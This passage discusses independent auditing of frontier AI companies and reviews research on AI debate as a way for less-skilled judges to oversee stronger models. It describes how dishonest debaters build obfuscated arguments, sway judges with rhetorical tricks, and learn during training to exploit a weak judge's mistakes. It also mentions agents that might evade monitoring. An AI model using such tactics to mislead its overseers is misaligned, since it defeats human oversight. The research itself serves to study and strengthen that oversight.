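| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping the agreement | January 2027 |

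The auditors are due a month before the standards, which cover the companies' own controls and are not rules for auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that these controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The published commitments do not state what an auditor must be able to see, how independent it must be or what it must publish. Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

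Each company will apparently choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat. Anthropic acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement when it announced that it would pay its evaluator, Accenture, directly. It said the money ought to come from a pool or from government, but that neither source existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

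A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in an evaluator. Besides expertise, the company asks for independence, meaning that evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it for money or operations. Accenture seems a poor fit because, although the firm is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, the staff who do the evaluating may lose their jobs if the contract ends.

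Amodei has called for a law requiring outside evaluators. His September essay proposed that every leading company give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made this one of five principles for legislation. The others are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and slower AI development overall.

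A law would remove Gyges's objection that a company can throw out a voluntary evaluator who displeases it, but would not by itself settle who picks the evaluators. Congress could require companies to pay into a fund in proportion to how much they spend on training, and have a public body assign the teams. This is the closest match to the system that worked in Gujarat. Putting six evaluators in each of the six companies would take 36 people. At $500,000 each, they would cost $18 million a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in its work with Accenture. Finding the people would be harder than paying them, since METR has only 27 technical staff and six of them are already at Anthropic.

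Government evaluators would not charge companies fees, but governments have interests too. They buy AI systems, want their own country's companies to stay ahead, and may be in a dispute with one of those companies. A company might reasonably fear an unfavourable report from an agency that answers to a hostile president. An evaluator that depends on the government for some things and on companies for others is perhaps safer than one that depends entirely on either.

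Companies that call for such rules may also gain from them. In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in Stigler's sense of rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. Auditors, risk assessments and delays burden large companies less than small ones, so large companies may welcome rules that keep new competitors out.

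The same charge against Amodei's 2026 proposals would be plausible for some kinds of rule. For example, a requirement to wait before building a stronger model would favour whichever company was ahead when it began. The charge fits embedded evaluators less well, because they would look most closely at the companies that proposed them, and their cost is small for any company that can afford to train a leading model. Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei from the other side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing that competition pushes companies towards recklessness, but noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Sacks and Karpf would disagree about almost everything else, but both have good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to write the rules.

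### Why the evaluators may have to be few and close

Some of the limits on access that critics dislike would be hard to avoid. A full public account of how a company trains its models would help its competitors, including reckless ones. A list of ways around OpenAI's monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it, possibly including the AI agents being monitored. If evaluators are to see this kind of information, someone has to limit the number of evaluators.

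Few people have the skills to test advanced AI, and most of them learned those skills at AI companies or alongside people who work there. Excluding everyone with a former colleague at Anthropic or OpenAI would leave evaluators who are independent but easily fooled. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests as important as access.

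Evaluators who work closely with a company also learn things they wouldn't find in any document. Those who eat with its engineers will hear which safety check everyone ignores. In the experiment with the hidden aim, the only team that failed was the one with the least access. A more detached evaluator, without a desk in the building, may see only what the company's lawyers have approved.

A tester's ties to a company are a reason to expect bias, but they do not prove it. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic while working inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

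An outsider should give those two judgements different weight. Suppose a strict evaluator approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, while a friendly evaluator approves 99% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. If a model is as likely to be safe as not before either of them looks at it, their verdicts change the odds as follows:

| Evaluator | Chance the model is safe if the evaluator approves | Chance the model is safe if the evaluator objects |
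|---|---|---|
| Strict | 82% | 11% |
| Friendly | 62% | 2% |

The friendly evaluator would seldom object without a serious reason, so its objections are stronger evidence than the strict evaluator's, though its approval is weaker evidence. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows how friendly METR is. But the more someone suspects METR of being too close to Anthropic, the more seriously they should take its doubts about the threshold, and the less they should be reassured by its agreement that the risk was low.

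A second team could make either verdict more useful. The review of OpenAI's monitoring took two people three weeks, so OpenAI could afford to have two people from another organisation, with different funders and personal ties, repeat it without seeing the first report. Both teams could keep the company's secrets and still publish whether they reached the same conclusions.

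## Debate experiments: can non-specialists judge between experts?

Few outsiders can check advanced AI, and most of those who can have ties to the companies that build it. One idea for involving more people is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and point out each other's errors, while someone who knows less than either decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Companies train AI models partly by having people rate the models' answers, which stops working once the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The three researchers hoped debate would let people keep giving useful ratings.

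### A short debate

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors illustrate it with two AI systems, Alice and Bob, advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. Each debater picks the strongest objection, so the judge never hears most of the considerations, such as which place has nicer beaches.

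The method can also handle questions the judge could never answer alone. Suppose Alice gives a wrong figure for the number of primes below a trillion. The judge can't count them, but can ask Alice how many lie in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 40 rounds the two disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues on similar theoretical grounds that a judge needs to inspect only a small part of a debate. The method's weak point turned out to be that Bob has to know which half is wrong every time.

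### Judges who could not see the evidence

Researchers first tested debate by asking a judge to answer a question about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters quoted passages to support their answers. Two studies from 2022, with people as debaters and only one or two turns each, found no significant benefit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with skilled human debaters and longer debates, but not when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

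In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. Judges who couldn't see the text questioned debaters who could, and became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. When judges heard instead from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that this happened because judges agreed more often with stronger advisers.

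A judge who can't follow a proof may gain nothing from seeing all of it, unlike a judge who only needs the right quotation from a hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate on nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each and weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the text was hidden, though no more than letting the judge read it. On mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden text, judges did little or no better with a debate than on their own. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues call this a weak test because the adviser was wrong so often.

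### What happened when people judged

Two later experiments asked people for their answers before and after hearing from AI. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus, to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 non-specialists to answer questions drawn from ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half of them began with a false belief about their subject.

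| Experiment | What the judges heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, with groups voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, about half of the judges who had the right answer gave it up when a single adviser argued against it. Debate protected judges from this, but the debaters had reference sources that the judges had not read, so part of the benefit may again have come from the information they supplied.

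Carro's result is smaller than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. Only the remaining seven or eight points suggest that people could tell who was right. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the nine-point gap between debate and a single adviser could also be due to chance. Voting and judges' confidence seem more promising. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another didn't help.

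Debaters can also sway judges with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side was told to use a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. Only 11% of participants correctly identified the trick. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect may be smaller in unselected debates.

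Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier, since there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The participants' explanations are a more useful clue. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

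### When the judge has the facts but lacks the skill

Outsiders usually lack the skill to check a specialist result, and the best test of debate under that condition uses AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of that model then generated reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model received the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct.

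The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In one of these, the judge could solve only about an eighth of the puzzles by itself, while the debater could solve five-eighths. The critic helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong solutions that judges approved. For example, a critic could name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could try it.

In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judges also checked far less once they had seen a critique, and tended to summarise it instead of testing it. So debate helped only when the judge checked the critic's objections rather than taking them on trust. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from one good critique.

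Debate also seems to help only judges above a minimum level of skill. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces this idea to a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell, and Elasky's team reached the same conclusion in *When does debate help a weak judge?* after adding mathematics problems. In Carro's experiment, a small Google model's score fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates. Very weak judges may need a different format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did about 6% better when the two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

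Few of these experiments trained the debaters to win, although training was the purpose of the original proposal. With enough training, a debater might learn to expose errors or to fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports encouraging results with a weaker AI judge. A model trained on one-sided arguments eventually learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and accuracy collapsed. Training with an opponent prevented the collapse, though accuracy levelled off lower than it did with training on the true answers.

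### Errors that neither side can find

Bob could catch Alice's false count of the primes because he always knew which half was wrong. In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe debates they ran between people on physics questions. They found that dishonest debaters could often make arguments in which both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the faulty step. They call these obfuscated arguments.

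Their simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some point and that there are none above it. Bob knows that one of these is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which would take far too long. If he guesses, Alice splits the claim he picks in the same way.

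A judge might see through this trick, since factoring is well known to be hard. The physics arguments were more difficult to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. The debater picks a plausible supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong, argues that it is true, and then supports that claim in the same way. After several rounds the argument probably contains some false claims, but even the debater doesn't know which ones.

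If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will miss the error 90% of the time. An honest argument of the same length always passes, so passing is very weak evidence that an argument is sound. Honest experts can rarely avoid long arguments, because much of what they know comes from experience and concepts that laypeople lack. Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of a claim without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step.

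### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and bets that Bob's figure is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts, and a person judges only the last one.

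Suppose Alice claims that a number has no factors up to its square root, and splits that range into ten parts. Bob knows that one part contains a factor but not which one, so he gives each part a 90% chance of containing none. If Alice bets that Bob's estimate for a part is too low, she gains 0.1 if the part contains no factor and loses 0.9 if it does. Nine of the ten parts contain none, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She could profit only if she knew which part contains the factor, and she doesn't. If none of the parts contained a factor, she would gain 0.1 on every bet, so Bob would lose by doubting an honest argument.

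This works less well for long chains of reasoning. If Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. By his figures, the whole argument probably contains a mistake, yet Alice gains only 0.001 by betting against any one of his figures. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore require arguments to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion. More precisely, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε, where ρ is a small number.

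Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, a sixth of all the studies could be worthless without changing the majority. ρ is 4 for that claim, but it can be as high as 1,000 for a proof in which 1,000 steps must all be right, so mathematical proofs are the hardest case. The rules reject an unstable argument even when it is true, which makes them safe but not very useful for such arguments.

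The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice can answer every question she raises, that Bob has somewhat more computing power than she does, and that the person judges the last part correctly. The proof concerns the best possible strategies, which training may not find. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained models to play games of this kind, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's shorter account of the work, praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

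The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the mistake, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### What debate would give a novice

Goldman's novice can't test most of what two disagreeing human experts say. A debate between AI systems would help mainly by narrowing the dispute to a point the novice can check. Differences in debating skill would also matter less, since both debaters are usually copies of one model. And the organisers can rerun the same debate with different judges or with the speaking order reversed, which nobody could ask of human experts such as Mochizuki and Scholze.

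But a dispute like theirs may not involve a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer may defend it as effectively as an honest opponent defends the true one. Two copies of one model may also share a mistaken belief, in which case neither will object to it and the debate will not reveal the mistake.

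Debate would add little to a complete Lean proof, but it could help with questions that a proof checker cannot settle, such as whether a formal statement accurately expresses the intended claim or whether a company's safety tests support its conclusions. A critic, like an AI that reads formal statements for errors, would be most useful when it named a specific fault that someone else could confirm. On present evidence, a verdict from ordinary people who have only read the arguments is too unreliable to settle such questions.

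### Who sets up the debate

The judge would still depend on whoever trained the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that judges became more accurate as their general ability rose, but assumed that the debaters were trying to defeat each other. If one company trains both, outsiders have to trust that both are trying to win when debating whether that company's newest model is safe.

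The organisers also choose the question, and a narrow one can leave out the most important risk. A debate about whether a model passed its tests would not reveal that the tests were too easy. The organisers also decide how long each side may speak and who judges, and Liu's results show how much presentation can matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments, because sound rules can't make up for bad judging.

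Carro's and Liu's teams have published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the analysis or show the same debates to new judges. It is harder to know whether a method works on questions that nobody has answered, because all these experiments measured accuracy against answers the researchers already had.

A company could make a debate about its own model more convincing by having a rival's AI argue the other side. The rival's AI would have no reason to withhold criticism, but the company would have to give it evidence that the company now keeps secret from competitors.
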